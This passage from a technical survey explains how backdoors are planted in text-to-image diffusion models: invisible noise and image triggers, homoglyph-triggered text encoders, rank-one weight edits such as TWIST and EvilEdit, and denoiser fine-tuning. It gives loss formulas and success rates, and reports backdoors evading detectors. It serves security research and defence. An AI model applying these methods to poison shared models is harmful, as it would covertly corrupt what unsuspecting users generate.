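The sampler also affects whether a defence works. Clipping blocked the hat under DDPM but failed under UniPC. With the grey box trigger and a 20% poison rate, clipping under UniPC left the hat almost intact, with an error of 0.0005, and ruined the ordinary images, with an FID of 109.

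### Triggers too faint to see

A stop sign used as a trigger is easy to spot in random noise, so Li, Ma and Cheng (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, trained the trigger along with the model. They alternated between the two. To train the trigger, they held the denoiser fixed, ran a few DDIM steps from noise containing the trigger, and adjusted the trigger to bring the result closer to the target. They then held the trigger fixed and trained the denoiser on clean and poisoned examples. Their loss term for poisoned examples, which they derived directly from DDIM, matches the one VillanDiffusion uses for deterministic samplers.

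The trigger could change each noise value by at most 0.2, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. On CIFAR-10, with a 5% poison rate, the average error for the hat was 0.003, and the FID was 11.76, compared with 12.80 for a clean model. A limit of 0.1 also worked. A trigger this faint can work because it covers the whole picture. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image shift by 0.2, the sum of the values, weighted by the trigger's pattern, lies 11 standard deviations from its usual value. A network that has learned the pattern can easily detect this shift, even though a person can't see it.

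Li and colleagues also made triggers that vary between samples, by drawing each from a Gaussian distribution around a learned pattern. The error fell to 0.00002. As they define it, however, such a trigger adds a second full-strength noise sample to the first, which raises the standard deviation from 1 to about 1.41, and anyone who measured the noise would notice the change.

But people rarely look at the starting noise, so making the trigger invisible there addresses a minor problem, and the attacker still has to get the trigger into the noise.

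### The program normally draws the noise

When someone types a prompt into an image generator, the program draws the starting noise from a random number generator. Neither the user nor the person who published the model handles that noise. Chou and colleagues write that a trigger can be in the initial noise, but their scenario, in which a user downloads a backdoored model, doesn't include a step that puts the trigger there.

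Choosing the random seed also gives an attacker little control. The seed only selects a sample of ordinary noise, which almost never contains a trigger large enough to work well.

An attacker who can change the noise inside a victim's program has usually broken into that program already, and could replace the finished picture directly without training a backdoor. This problem applies to both of the changes TrojDiff needs, one to the noise and one to the sampling code.

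Some software, including programming libraries such as Diffusers, lets the caller supply the starting noise, and a hosted service could offer its customers the same option. A customer could then activate a backdoor in the service's model, but that customer would also be the one who receives the picture. A customer might do this to embarrass the company or get around its content rules, and a model's owner could do it to check whether a service is running a stolen copy. A distant attacker who wants to choose what an innocent user sees needs the trigger to be in something the user gets from other people and feeds to the model, such as a picture, because this option doesn't give the attacker control over that user's noise.

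### Triggers in pictures that users supply

In image-to-image generation, the program does not start from pure noise. It adds some noise to the user's picture and then removes it under the guidance of a prompt. A setting called strength decides how much noise goes in. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Parasite*, exploit the fact that part of the picture survives. They hide the target inside the input picture by slightly changing its frequency components, much as some invisible watermarks do. In training, the denoiser learns to treat everything in the marked picture except the hidden target as noise:

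ε_y = (x_t − √ᾱ_t · y)/√(1 − ᾱ_t)

This is the correct noise estimate for a noisy picture of y, so it needs no separate term for each sampler. It also lets the attacker choose new targets after training, because the trigger contains the target.

Chen and colleagues tested Parasite on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Realistic Vision 4.0. They report success rates of 99.1% and 98.4% for a fixed picture of a hat, but don't define success. For Chinese characters absent from the poisoned data, the rates were 97.6% and 98.1%. One pass through the training data was enough to implant the backdoor. Two detection methods, Elijah and TERD, flagged none of the backdoors. Li and colleagues explain that Elijah cannot find their own image triggers because it looks for a shift in the starting noise, and there is none.

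Parasite depends heavily on the strength setting. At 0.2 the target was clear, at 0.4 and 0.6 it blended into the background, and above 0.8 it was gone. On Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule, the input picture has a weight of about 0.87 at a strength of 0.2 but only 0.19 at 0.8, so a user who asks for large changes removes most of the trigger. Chen and colleagues also have the attacker submit the marked picture. An attacker who posted it online for others to edit would be more worrying, but the picture might then be resized and compressed. Chen and colleagues expect the hidden information to survive moderate compression but do not report testing this.

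Inpainting, in which the model fills in a missing part of a picture, can be attacked in a similar way. Chou and colleagues gave VillanDiffusion models damaged CIFAR-10 pictures to repair. With the stop sign trigger, a 20% poison rate and the UniPC sampler, the error for the hat was 0.002 when the damage was added noise or a missing line, and 0.022 when a box was missing.

Li and colleagues attacked a text-guided version, where the denoiser receives the masked picture, the mask and the prompt as separate inputs at every step. Only the picture carries the trigger and the starting noise stays ordinary, so the training target is plain ε even for poisoned examples, and the term no longer has to be matched to the sampler. A small network generates a different trigger for each picture, changing no value by more than 0.04 and leaving the masked area blank. After about 30 minutes of fine-tuning, the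 model produced the hat regardless of the prompt, with an average error of 0.007. FID was 1.01, compared with 1.00 for the clean model.

However, the network that writes the trigger needs to see the mask. If an attacker marks a photograph and posts it online, whoever edits it will choose the mask later, and Li and colleagues did not test this case. *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking* (2025) describes a simpler approach for editing models, which uses existing watermarking networks to hide the trigger in the input picture.

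ControlNet is an add-on network that guides Stable Diffusion with a second image, such as a map of edges or a pose. Lapid and Dubin (2025), in *Losing Control*, put a company logo in the corner of some training photographs, recomputed the edge maps and paired them with a sexually explicit picture. They changed only the data, not the standard training loss. The logo covered 10% of the image, so it was not especially subtle. They trained on 1,000 images at a time and counted a success only if a classifier judged the output explicit and CLIP found it similar to the attacker's picture. With 50 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded on 100% of ImageNet test images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on 98% with version 2. On faces, the rates were 96% and 74%. The rate for faces on version 2 was 98% with only 10 poisoned examples, higher than with 50, so results probably vary considerably between training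 runs.

The backdoor almost never worked when the ControlNet weight, which the user sets, was below 0.4. The number of sampling steps made little difference. A logo is a more practical trigger than a pattern in noise because it can reach the model without the attacker's help. If the attacker picks a logo that already appears in many photographs, someone will eventually use one of those photographs as a guide.

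Diffusion bridges start from the user's image instead of separate noise and transform it into another image, for example a damaged photograph into a restored one. *GoodDiffusion* (2026) describes the backdoor attack as adding a pattern to the input image and training on clean and marked pairs together. In *MixBridge* (2025), different patterns lead the same model to different outputs. Because the user supplies the starting point by design, it is reasonable to assume that an attacker can control it, which is not the case for ordinary text-to-image generation.

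Experiments with triggers in the starting noise show that a denoiser can learn a second mapping from noise to image with little damage to its ordinary output, and that the backdoor works with unmodified sampling code. They show much less about the risk to users, because they begin with the trigger already in place. Someone who only types prompts into trustworthy software is very unlikely to encounter such a trigger. People who use downloaded models to edit other people's images are more exposed, although the evidence for this risk comes mostly from tests in which researchers added the trigger to the images and fed them to the model themselves.

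## Triggers planted in the text encoder

An attacker can put a trigger in a prompt much more easily than in the starting noise, and can make a generator react to it by altering only the text encoder. Many people download this component separately. *TWIST* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three most popular text encoders on Civitai had about 115,000, 64,000 and 18,000 downloads.

### Two letters that look the same

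Suppose someone writes "a boat on a lake" and a prompt tool replaces the "o" in "on" with a Cyrillic "о". The prompt looks the same on screen, but Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, lists the Latin letter as U+006F and the Cyrillic one as U+043E. UTF-8, the usual format for storing text, uses one byte for the Latin letter and two for the Cyrillic one.

CLIP's tokenizer builds tokens by merging bytes that often occur together. "On" is so common in English that it has its own token. A Cyrillic "о" followed by a Latin "n" almost never occurs, so the tokenizer splits a word spelled that way into at least two tokens, none of which is the token for "on".

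Homoglyphs are characters that look alike but have different codes, and even an encoder without a backdoor reacts to them. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) prompted DALL-E 2 with "A city in bright sunshine". When they replaced the "A" with a Greek capital alpha, the model produced cities with traditional Greek architecture. They traced the effect to CLIP's text encoder, which places characters from the same script close together. A version of CLIP trained on about a hundred languages showed no significant bias of this kind. A homoglyph backdoor replaces these accidental associations with one the attacker chose.

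### Training a copy against the original

The attack in *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek et al.) starts with two identical copies of CLIP's text encoder. The attacker freezes one, the teacher E, then trains and publishes the other, the student Ẽ. Training requires English captions but no images, because the teacher's outputs serve as all the training targets.

At each step, the attacker passes a batch of ordinary captions w through both encoders and measures how well the results agree:

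L_utility = −average of cos(E(w), Ẽ(w))

Here cos is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. The attacker then takes a second batch of captions v, inserts the trigger t into each and passes them through the student. The teacher receives y_t, the text that describes what the attacker wants:

L_backdoor = −average of cos(E(y_t), Ẽ(v ⊕ t))

The symbol ⊕ stands for inserting the trigger. The student's weights change to reduce the weighted sum

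L = L_utility + β · L_backdoor, with β = 0.1

Before training, the student is identical to the teacher, so the utility loss is −1. Triggered captions have an average similarity of 0.22 to the target text, which makes the total loss −1 − 0.1 × 0.22 = −1.022. After training, the similarities on test captions were 0.98 for ordinary prompts and 0.89 for triggered ones, for a total loss of −1.069. Similarity fell by 0.02 on ordinary prompts but rose by 0.67 on triggered ones, enough to lower the total loss even though the triggered term has a tenth of the weight.

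Struppek and colleagues varied β to see how much the balance matters. They also paired each text encoder with CLIP's clean image encoder and used the pair to classify photographs from ImageNet-V2, a standard test set, by finding the class name whose vector was closest to the photograph's.

| Training | Triggered prompts: similarity to target | Ordinary prompts: similarity to clean encoder | ImageNet-V2 accuracy |
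|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean encoder) | 0.22 | 1.00 | 69.8% |
| β = 0 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 69.1% |
| β = 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 69.3% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 69.2% |
| β = 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 69.0% |
| β = 10 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 8.8% |
| Backdoor loss only | 0.99 | 0.27 | 2.2% |

Any β from 0.05 to 1 works, so the attacker does not have to tune it carefully. Without the utility loss, the student maps almost every input to the target and is useless as an encoder. The encoder trained with β = 0 has no backdoor, yet its accuracy fell about as much as that of the backdoored encoders, so the small drop at β = 0.1 seems to come from fine-tuning itself. Accuracy on ImageNet would not reveal the damage that Chen and Zhu found on prompts close to the target.

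### Replacing the prompt or adding to it

y_t determines what the backdoor does. In a target prompt attack, y_t is the same for every caption, such as "A photo of Rick Astley dancing". During training, the attacker replaces every Latin "o" in a caption with a Cyrillic "о", and the student learns to ignore the rest of the caption.

A target attribute attack keeps most of the prompt. The trigger is a single changed letter, and y_t is the original caption with the attribute replacing the word that contains it. If the caption is "a boat on a lake", the trigger is in "on" and the attribute is "black and white photo", the teacher receives "a boat black and white photo a lake". This isn't grammatical, but it still describes a boat, a lake and a style. Because the attribute replaces a word, Struppek and colleagues put the trigger in an extra keyword at the end of the prompt when they wanted to change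 only the style.

In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Greek, Korean and Armenian look-alikes worked as well as the Cyrillic letter. Emojis and whole words can also serve as triggers, so a filter that rejects non-Latin letters would stop only some versions of the attack.

Struppek and colleagues also trained up to 32 backdoors into one encoder, each with its own trigger. With target prompts, adding more backdoors moved the triggered vectors somewhat further from their targets and slightly lowered ImageNet accuracy. Neither measure changed much with target attributes. Even with 32 target prompts, the triggers reliably produced the intended pictures.

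The attack has two reported weaknesses. It sometimes fails to change the attributes of subjects with a very distinctive appearance, such as the actor Steve Carell. The target prompt also does not always fully override the original, particularly when the trigger is in an added keyword. Sometimes the attacker has to change more than one character.

The design of CLIP's text encoder probably explains why parts of the original prompt remain in the image. The encoder computes each token's vector only from that token and the ones before it. If the trigger comes at the end of "a boat on a lake, oil painting", it can't affect the vectors for the boat and the lake. Only the trigger's own vector and those after it, including the padding that fills the list to its fixed length, can encode the target. The denoiser therefore receives a mixture of the original description and the target.

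### Why the denoiser needs no change

The student's vectors for a triggered prompt are close to those the clean encoder would produce for the attacker's text, so the denoiser can already generate images from them. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the 2024 paper that introduced Stable Diffusion 3, shows how separate the encoder and the denoiser are. It used ready-made, frozen text encoders and computed the vectors for all training captions once in advance.

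The attacker starts from a copy of the original encoder because the denoiser depends on how that encoder arranges its vectors. An encoder trained from scratch would almost certainly arrange them differently, as Struppek and colleagues point out in their work on homoglyphs, and the denoiser would need retraining to use them. The utility loss preserves the original arrangement. Relying on the existing generator also limits the attack, because a backdoor cannot make it draw anything it could not already draw.

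Other programs that use the same encoder inherit the backdoor. Image search with CLIP, for example, turns a query into a vector and returns the pictures whose vectors are closest. Struppek and colleagues put an encoder with 32 backdoors into CLIP Retrieval, a tool for searching the web images in the LAION-5B dataset, without adapting it for search. They entered "A boat on a lake, oil painting" 32 times, with a different trigger character each time, and the search returned pictures close to the 32 hidden targets. An attacker targeting an image generator could therefore also affect search tools built by people who have never used that generator.

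### Generators with several encoders

The three text encoders in Stable Diffusion 3 are CLIP-L, the larger CLIP-G, and T5-XXL, a language model that accounts for about 85% of their combined 5.6 billion parameters. If an attacker alters one of them, the other two still encode the original prompt. Chen and colleagues trained a backdoor into each encoder separately, using the same two losses with β = 0.9, and tested every combination of altered and clean encoders. The trigger was always a Cyrillic "о".

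The number of encoders the attack had to alter depended on the target. Altering CLIP-G alone was enough to turn a dog into a cat, a cup or a banana. Changing the style, or changing an action such as pointing into holding, required altering both CLIP encoders. Replacing the whole prompt reliably required altering all three encoders, because altering just the two CLIP encoders worked only 70% of the time.

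They then repeated the attacks with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning:

| Target | Encoders altered | Success, all weights trained | Success, LoRA | Weights trained with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | All three | 97.8% | 99% | 11.4 million |
| Object | CLIP-G | 100% | 99% | 6.3 million |
| Style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 99.6% | 100% | 8.1 million |
| Action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% | 77% | 8.1 million |

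The differences between the two methods are too small to mean much, given that Chen and colleagues used only 50 test captions for the whole-prompt and style targets. But LoRA clearly does not weaken the attack. Altering T5 as well did not improve the success rate for actions, which stayed at 76%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the denoiser has more influence on how people and objects interact, and that the text vectors only partly determine this.

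Surprisingly, poisoning CLIP-G alone can replace an object even though two clean encoders still receive the original prompt. The choice of trigger may have helped, because a Cyrillic letter in the middle of "dog" also breaks up the word for the clean encoders and probably weakens their signal for a dog. An ordinary word as the trigger would be a harder test.

Which encoder an attacker would alter also depends on how the generator combines its encoders. According to *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025), Stable Diffusion 3 joins the vectors from CLIP and T5 into one sequence. FLUX.1 takes its sequence from T5 alone and uses CLIP only for a single summary vector that adjusts the network's layers. An attacker who wants to swap objects in FLUX.1's images would therefore expect to alter T5, and TWIST confirms that this works.

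### Editing one matrix

TWIST does without the fine-tuning. Li and colleagues change a single weight matrix W in the seventh layer of CLIP's text encoder by adding the product of two vectors:

W′ = W + a bᵀ, so that W′x = Wx + (b · x) a

Here x is the matrix's input for a given token. The vector b points in the direction of the average x that the trigger word produces across a range of sentences. For the trigger, b · x is large and the layer's output shifts by a multiple of a. For most other words, b · x should be close to zero, so the output barely changes.

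An optimiser finds a suitable shift in at most 100 rounds. It moves the encoder's final output for the trigger towards the clean encoder's output for the target, and it penalises large changes. The matrix has 2.36 million entries, but a and b together have only 3,840. Editing layers near the beginning or end of the encoder worked much less well.

The attack succeeded on 100% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 98% from versions 2.1 and XL, and 95% from FLUX.1 when the trigger was "dog" and the target was "cat". For FLUX.1, Li and colleagues edited only T5. An asterisk also worked as a trigger. Users would soon notice a trigger like "dog", because ordinary requests for dogs would produce images of cats.

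In a test over five targets, TWIST, by Li and colleagues, succeeded 91.0% of the time and the older attack by Struppek and colleagues 90.4%. TWIST's advantages over the older attack are that it needs no caption dataset and takes 25 seconds instead of 53. Li and colleagues describe TWIST as a 78% improvement on the state of the art, but that figure compares it with a method that edits cross-attention, in the same test.

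TWIST also appears to work on more models than the older attack, though the evidence conflicts. When Li and colleagues used the older attack to swap an object, it never succeeded on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and succeeded 79% of the time on XL. Chen and colleagues got 98% on XL with the same method and task. The failure on version 2.1 may therefore come from the training settings rather than resistance in the encoder, which TWIST altered without difficulty.

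Users often add LoRA files to a generator, and these can interfere with a backdoor in the encoder. Li and colleagues tested ten files from Civitai. The dog-to-cat backdoor still worked 88% of the time on average with the five files unrelated to dogs, and 64% with the five dog-related files, one of which disabled it completely.

### Backdoor, edit or safeguard?

Struppek and colleagues trained an encoder to ignore words for nudity, using a target attribute attack in which the attribute was an empty string. The encoder's behavior meets the definition of a backdoor. One could also call the encoder an edit, because of how they changed its weights, or a safeguard, because of why they changed them.

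It seems better to define a backdoor without requiring secrecy, and to ask separately whether users know about the behaviour and have agreed to it. If secrecy were required, a file that blocks certain words would change from a backdoor to a safety feature once its publisher listed those words, and no one could tell which it was by inspecting the weights.

The method is a limited safeguard because it blocks words rather than the concepts behind them. Struppek and colleagues note that a prompt about taking a shower might still produce nudity. They show example images but do not measure how often the method works. Anyone who runs the generator on their own computer can also restore the original encoder.

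Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2023) tested a similar use much more thoroughly in *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors*, and they do call it a backdoor. They trained CLIP's text encoder to treat a person's name as the word "human", using nearly the same two losses plus a penalty for moving the weights far from their original values. They checked the result with a privacy attack that matches photographs of people to their names to reveal whose pictures were in the training data. They chose people on whom this attack had succeeded, and after the encoder was retrained it failed on all of them, even with 64 names removed at once. ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.05 percentage points with the penalty and 0.68 without it.

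Hintersdorf and colleagues object to using a simple list of forbidden names, although it would be easier to build, because developers would have to ship the list with the model, which would itself reveal private information. Their own method can also expose the names, since someone with the original encoder could run a list of celebrities through both versions and see which names are encoded differently. They also expect that removing "Arnold Schwarzenegger" would not remove nicknames such as "Terminator".

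The same kind of training does not always produce a backdoor. In their homoglyph paper, Struppek and colleagues trained an encoder to treat five look-alike characters as the Latin "o", which removed nearly all of the cultural bias those characters had caused. The characters now make almost no difference to the picture and activate nothing, so condition (b) fails.

*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) altered the source code of the text encoders in Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. When a Cyrillic "о" appears in the prompt, the added code shifts the encoder's internal vectors towards nudity or violence. This attack doesn't meet condition (a), which requires a change to the weights or the training data. But the harm still comes from the generated picture, so it makes sense to call this a backdoor and to extend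 condition (a) to the code that computes the model's output. A user who checked only that the weights matched the official release would miss the backdoor.

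## Triggers written into the denoising network and its cross-attention

A backdoor in the denoiser, unlike one in the text encoder, remains if the user restores the original encoder, and it can produce images that no ordinary prompt would. The attacker can retrain the denoiser on pictures and captions, or use a formula to rewrite some of its matrices. With either method, the difficulty is keeping the change from affecting prompts that resemble the trigger.

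### Training against a frozen denoiser

Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, fine-tuned the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and did not change its text encoder. Their attack, BadT2I, uses two copies of the denoiser, much as Struppek and colleagues used two copies of the encoder. The attacker freezes one copy, ε̂, and trains the other, ε_θ.

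Suppose the trigger should turn every picture black and white. The trained copy receives a noisy latent z_t and a caption with the trigger in it. The frozen copy receives the same latent and the same caption with "black and white photo" added. The loss is the squared difference between their noise estimates, averaged over captions, noise samples and time steps:

L_style = E ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c_trigger) − ε̂(z_t, t, c_style)‖²

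Here c_trigger and c_style are the text encoder's vectors for the two captions. A second loss keeps the copies in agreement on ordinary captions:

L_reg = E ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε̂(z_t, t, c)‖²

Zhai and colleagues gave the two losses equal weight.

To swap one object for another, such as a dog for a cat, they used 250 captioned pictures of each animal. They took a cat picture, changed "cat" to "dog" in its caption and added the trigger. The trained copy received this altered caption and the frozen copy received the original. Because only the captions are altered, the attacker does not need to produce a cat version of every dog picture. They used the dog pictures, with their original captions, for L_reg.

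The frozen copy is not useful when the target is an exact patch of pixels, because no prompt reliably makes a clean model produce that patch. For these targets, Zhai and colleagues pasted a 128-by-128-pixel patch into the upper left corner of the training pictures and trained the denoiser to predict the true noise, as in ordinary training.

The trigger was a zero-width space, a character that takes up no room on screen. Zhai and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each target to measure success.

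| Target | Training steps | Success rate | FID (clean model: 12.97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (three versions) | 2,000 | 88.5% to 98.8% | 13.00 to 13.44 |
| Dog to cat | 8,000 | 65.8% | 12.75 |
| Motorbike to bicycle | 8,000 | 73.0% | 12.95 |
| Black and white photo | 8,000 | 75.7% | 13.16 |
| Watercolour painting | 8,000 | 60.1% | 13.25 |
| Oil painting | 8,000 | 64.9% | 13.16 |

The denoiser learned the patches faster and more reliably than the objects and styles. Success with objects and styles had levelled off by 8,000 steps, so longer training would probably not have helped much.

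The object backdoor did more than swap one word for another, since triggered prompts with "puppy", a word absent from the training captions, produced kittens. Zhai and colleagues also used cross-attention to map which parts of the picture the trigger influenced. The trigger for the patch backdoor mostly influenced the patch, while the trigger for the dog-to-cat backdoor mostly influenced the nose, whiskers and ears, where a cat differs most from a dog.

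Ordinary words can turn up in a prompt by accident, which an invisible character almost never does. When Zhai and colleagues used "I love diffusion" as the trigger, prompts containing only some of those words also produced the patch. They fixed this by changing the captions in L_reg. Half the time they put some of the trigger's words at the front of an ordinary caption, and half the time they inserted the whole phrase somewhere other than the front. After that, the patch appeared only when a prompt began with the complete phrase.

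The backdoor survived further training on ordinary data. After 10,000 more steps, the mean squared error between the patch region and the target was still only 0.068. The backdoor disappeared quickly when the new training data included normal pictures with captions that began with the trigger, but a user would have to know the trigger to build such data.

### Changing cross-attention with a formula

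BadT2I changes all 860 million weights of the denoiser. *EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) changes 19 million of them, about 2.2%, in one second and without images or captions. It edits only the matrices that turn the prompt's vectors into keys and values in the cross-attention layers. If these matrices give the trigger the same keys and values as the target, the rest of the denoiser cannot distinguish them.

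Let W_0 be one of the clean matrices, c the encoder's vector for the trigger and c′ its vector for the target. The attacker looks for a new matrix W that minimises

|Wc − W_0c′|² + λ|W − W_0|²

The first term is small when the trigger produces what the target used to produce. The second is small when the matrix has changed little, and λ sets their relative weight.

To solve this, write W = W_0 + D, where D is the change, and let e = W_0(c′ − c), the shift that the trigger's output needs. The expression becomes |Dc − e|² + λ|D|². At the minimum its derivative with respect to D is zero:

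(Dc − e)cᵀ + λD = 0

So λD equals (e − Dc)cᵀ, which means that D must be some vector a multiplied by cᵀ. Putting D = acᵀ back into the equation gives λa = e − |c|²a, so a = e/(λ + |c|²), and

W = W_0 + W_0(c′ − c)cᵀ / (λ + |c|²)

Wang and colleagues write the solution as (W_0c′cᵀ + λW_0)(ccᵀ + λI)⁻¹. Multiplying either version by (ccᵀ + λI) gives W_0c′cᵀ + λW_0, so they are the same matrix. The attacker applies the formula to each key and value matrix in turn. Like TWIST's edit to the text encoder, the change is the product of two vectors, but here the attacker doesn't need an optimiser to find them.

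EvilEdit follows a derivation by Orgad and colleagues, who used it to change what a generator assumes about a concept. Whether EvilEdit meets the four-part definition of a backdoor depends on the trigger. The model looks normal on most prompts if the trigger is a phrase like "beautiful cat", but condition (d) hardly holds if it is just "cat", or "dog" as in TWIST.

### Why similar words move too

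For any vector v, the edited matrix gives

Wv = W_0[v + s(c′ − c)], where s = (c · v)/(λ + |c|²)

Every word therefore moves in the same direction as the trigger, by an amount that depends on how closely it resembles the trigger. In a two-dimensional example, let W_0 be the identity matrix, so that a clean model leaves vectors unchanged, and let c = (1, 0), c′ = (0, 1) and λ = 0.1. For the trigger, s = 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and the vector moves to (0.09, 0.91), close to the target. A word at right angles to the trigger has s = 0 and does not move. But a word at (0.6, 0.8), which nobody chose as a trigger, has s = 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55, and moves to (0.05, 1.35), almost exactly in the target's direction.

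This is a serious problem for a phrase, because the encoder's vectors for "cat" and "beautiful cat" are similar. Wang and colleagues found that without further protection, either "beautiful" or "cat" alone could set off the backdoor. Their remedy is a whitelist of protected words with vectors p_i, each of which adds a term |Wp_i − W_0p_i|² to the expression. The same steps as before then lead to

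W = W_0 + W_0(c′ − c)cᵀ(ccᵀ + Σ p_ip_iᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Protection has a cost, which shows up when the word at (0.6, 0.8) goes on the whitelist in the two-dimensional example:

| Word | Clean model | Basic edit | Edit with the similar word protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | (1, 0) | (0.09, 0.91) | (0.13, 0.87) |
| Similar word | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.05, 1.35) | (0.53, 0.87) |
| Target | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.56, 0.44) |

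The similar word now stays near its old position, but the target word, which the basic edit left untouched, has moved more than halfway towards the trigger. The edit has to act on whatever distinguishes the trigger from the protected word, and other words share that feature to some degree. A real encoder's vectors have 768 dimensions, which makes such collisions much easier to avoid, but the attacker can only protect words on the list. Chen and Zhu trace the damage they found in backdoored text encoders to a similar low-rank change.

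Wang and colleagues varied λ from 0.001 to 1,000 and found that at 0.001 the model no longer worked properly even on ordinary prompts. The whitelist probably explains this too. With almost no penalty on the size of the change, the solution has to treat "beautiful cat" and "cat" completely differently although their vectors are close together, which takes a very large change to the matrix. Under the basic formula, without a whitelist, the change hardly grows once λ is far below |c|².

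The default, λ = 1, barely weakens the edit because the vectors from CLIP's text encoder have a length of roughly 28, which puts |c|² in the hundreds. In the two-dimensional example, the same λ would move the trigger only halfway to the target.

With "beautiful cat" as the trigger and a zebra as the target, a classifier found a zebra in all 1,000 images that the backdoored Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from the prompt "a photo of a beautiful cat". This success rate may not hold for longer prompts, for which Wang and colleagues show only examples. FID on ordinary captions was 16.29, compared with 16.16 for the clean model. If the target picture is hard to describe, the attacker can first search for a vector that reproduces it and then use that vector as c′. The search added about five minutes.

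Wang and colleagues say that the edit works on any text-to-image diffusion model because it needs only the cross-attention layers. That claim seems too broad, since some newer models process text and image tokens together. After the first layer of these models, a word's vector depends on the partly generated image, so there is no fixed c to put into the formula.

An attacker can also train the key and value matrices instead of calculating them. *Key-Value Mapping-Based Text-to-Image Diffusion Model Backdoor Attacks* (2026) reports a 97.2% success rate from fine-tuning about 5% of the parameters this way, with a particular object as the target instead of a whole class.

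### Triggers defined by meaning

In EvilEdit, prompts similar to the trigger also activate the backdoor, as an unintended side effect. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) produces this effect deliberately. Its trigger is a scene with a subject, an action, an object and a place, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, and any wording of that scene should activate the backdoor. "Across the yard, a cat gracefully pursued the butterfly" does, and so does a version with emojis in place of some words.

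The attack, SemBD, trains the key and value matrices on 11 wordings of the scene, so that each wording produces the keys and values that the clean matrices produce for the target prompt. A second loss trains the matrices to match the clean ones on fragments of the trigger sentences. The combined objective is close to EvilEdit's with 11 triggers and a long whitelist, but Chen and colleagues minimise it with 800 steps of gradient descent. The target prompt describes several related things instead of one, which spreads the trigger's influence over the picture and makes the backdoor harder to detect.

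They then tested 100 new wordings written by GPT-5. The backdoor worked for all of them on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Across five pairs of trigger and target, its success rate averaged 99.9% on that model and 99.6% on SDXL. Training on only a few wordings gave low or erratic success, presumably because those wordings did not cover enough of the ways to describe the scene.

The fragments matter even more than they did for BadT2I. Without them, incomplete descriptions activated the backdoor 78% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 81% on SDXL. With them, the rates fell to 3% and 6%. Those averages make the boundary look sharper than it is, because prompts that lacked just one part of the scene did considerably worse:

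| What the prompt lacks | False activations, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | False activations, SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| Action | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Object | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Place | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two of the four | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| All four (unrelated prompt) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Complete descriptions are harder to separate from other prompts on SDXL than on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On SDXL, the average CLIP similarity to the trigger was 0.94 for complete descriptions, 0.91 for those without a subject and 0.78 for unrelated prompts. The corresponding values on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were 0.81, 0.66 and 0.19. When Chen and colleagues doubled the weight of the loss on incomplete descriptions for SDXL, false activations rose from 6% to 10% and the success rate fell to 85%.

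SemBD's trigger is a meaning, which is a feature of the input, so it satisfies condition (b). As with "cool car", the attacker can wait for users to activate the backdoor but cannot keep the trigger secret by choosing unusual words. Users will eventually expose the backdoor if the trigger scene is popular, but may never activate it if the scene is very rare.

### Which layers and which time steps

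BadT2I trains the whole denoiser at every time step, and much of that training appears unnecessary. In *BadBlocks*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared clean and backdoored denoisers and found the largest weight changes in the normalisation layers, then the convolutional layers, then the attention blocks. They then froze everything except parts of the U-Net's last upsampling block, which brings the latent back to full resolution, leaving 18 million weights to train.

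The attack succeeded at least 99.8% of the time on each of three models, and it raised FID on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 17.98 to 18.78. On the same GPU, one pass through 20,000 samples took 1.4 hours and 5.6 GB of memory, compared with 7.5 hours and 18.5 GB for BadT2I. However, Wu and colleagues judged success by how closely the output resembled a target image. Copying an image may be easier for the last block than replacing a dog with a cat while keeping the rest of the scene.

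In *STEDiff*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that gradients from backdoor training accumulate abnormally in the network, and that only a limited subset of time steps contributes much. An attack based on both findings planted backdoors up to 15 times faster and with 82% less graphics memory. They also used these patterns to build a detector.

Backdoors depend on the earlier denoising steps. *Backdoor Sentinel* describes an attacker who knows that a detector ignores the last 40% of denoising and so trains the backdoor only there, with a success rate of zero. On Stable Diffusion's usual schedule, the image has a weight of 0.65 and the noise 0.76 at the start of that last 40%. The layout and main objects are largely settled by then, and the remaining steps refine details. BadBlocks is consistent with this because the last block of the network runs at every time step, including the early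 ones that determine what the picture will contain.

*Gungnir* (2025) attacks image-to-image generation, using the style of the input picture as the trigger. When training enforced the trigger at every time step, the model overfitted badly, and the denoiser seemed to treat leftover noise as part of the trigger. Restricting training to a short window of steps made the backdoor more reliable.

### Several backdoors in one model

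A denoiser can hold a few backdoors with little effect on their success rates. Zhai and colleagues trained a patch, an object and a style backdoor into one model, each with its own trigger, and success rates stayed within about four percentage points of those for separate models. Wang and colleagues put five EvilEdit backdoors into one model in a single edit and still had a success rate of 99.5%, although each added backdoor moved the model's ordinary pictures further from the clean model's.

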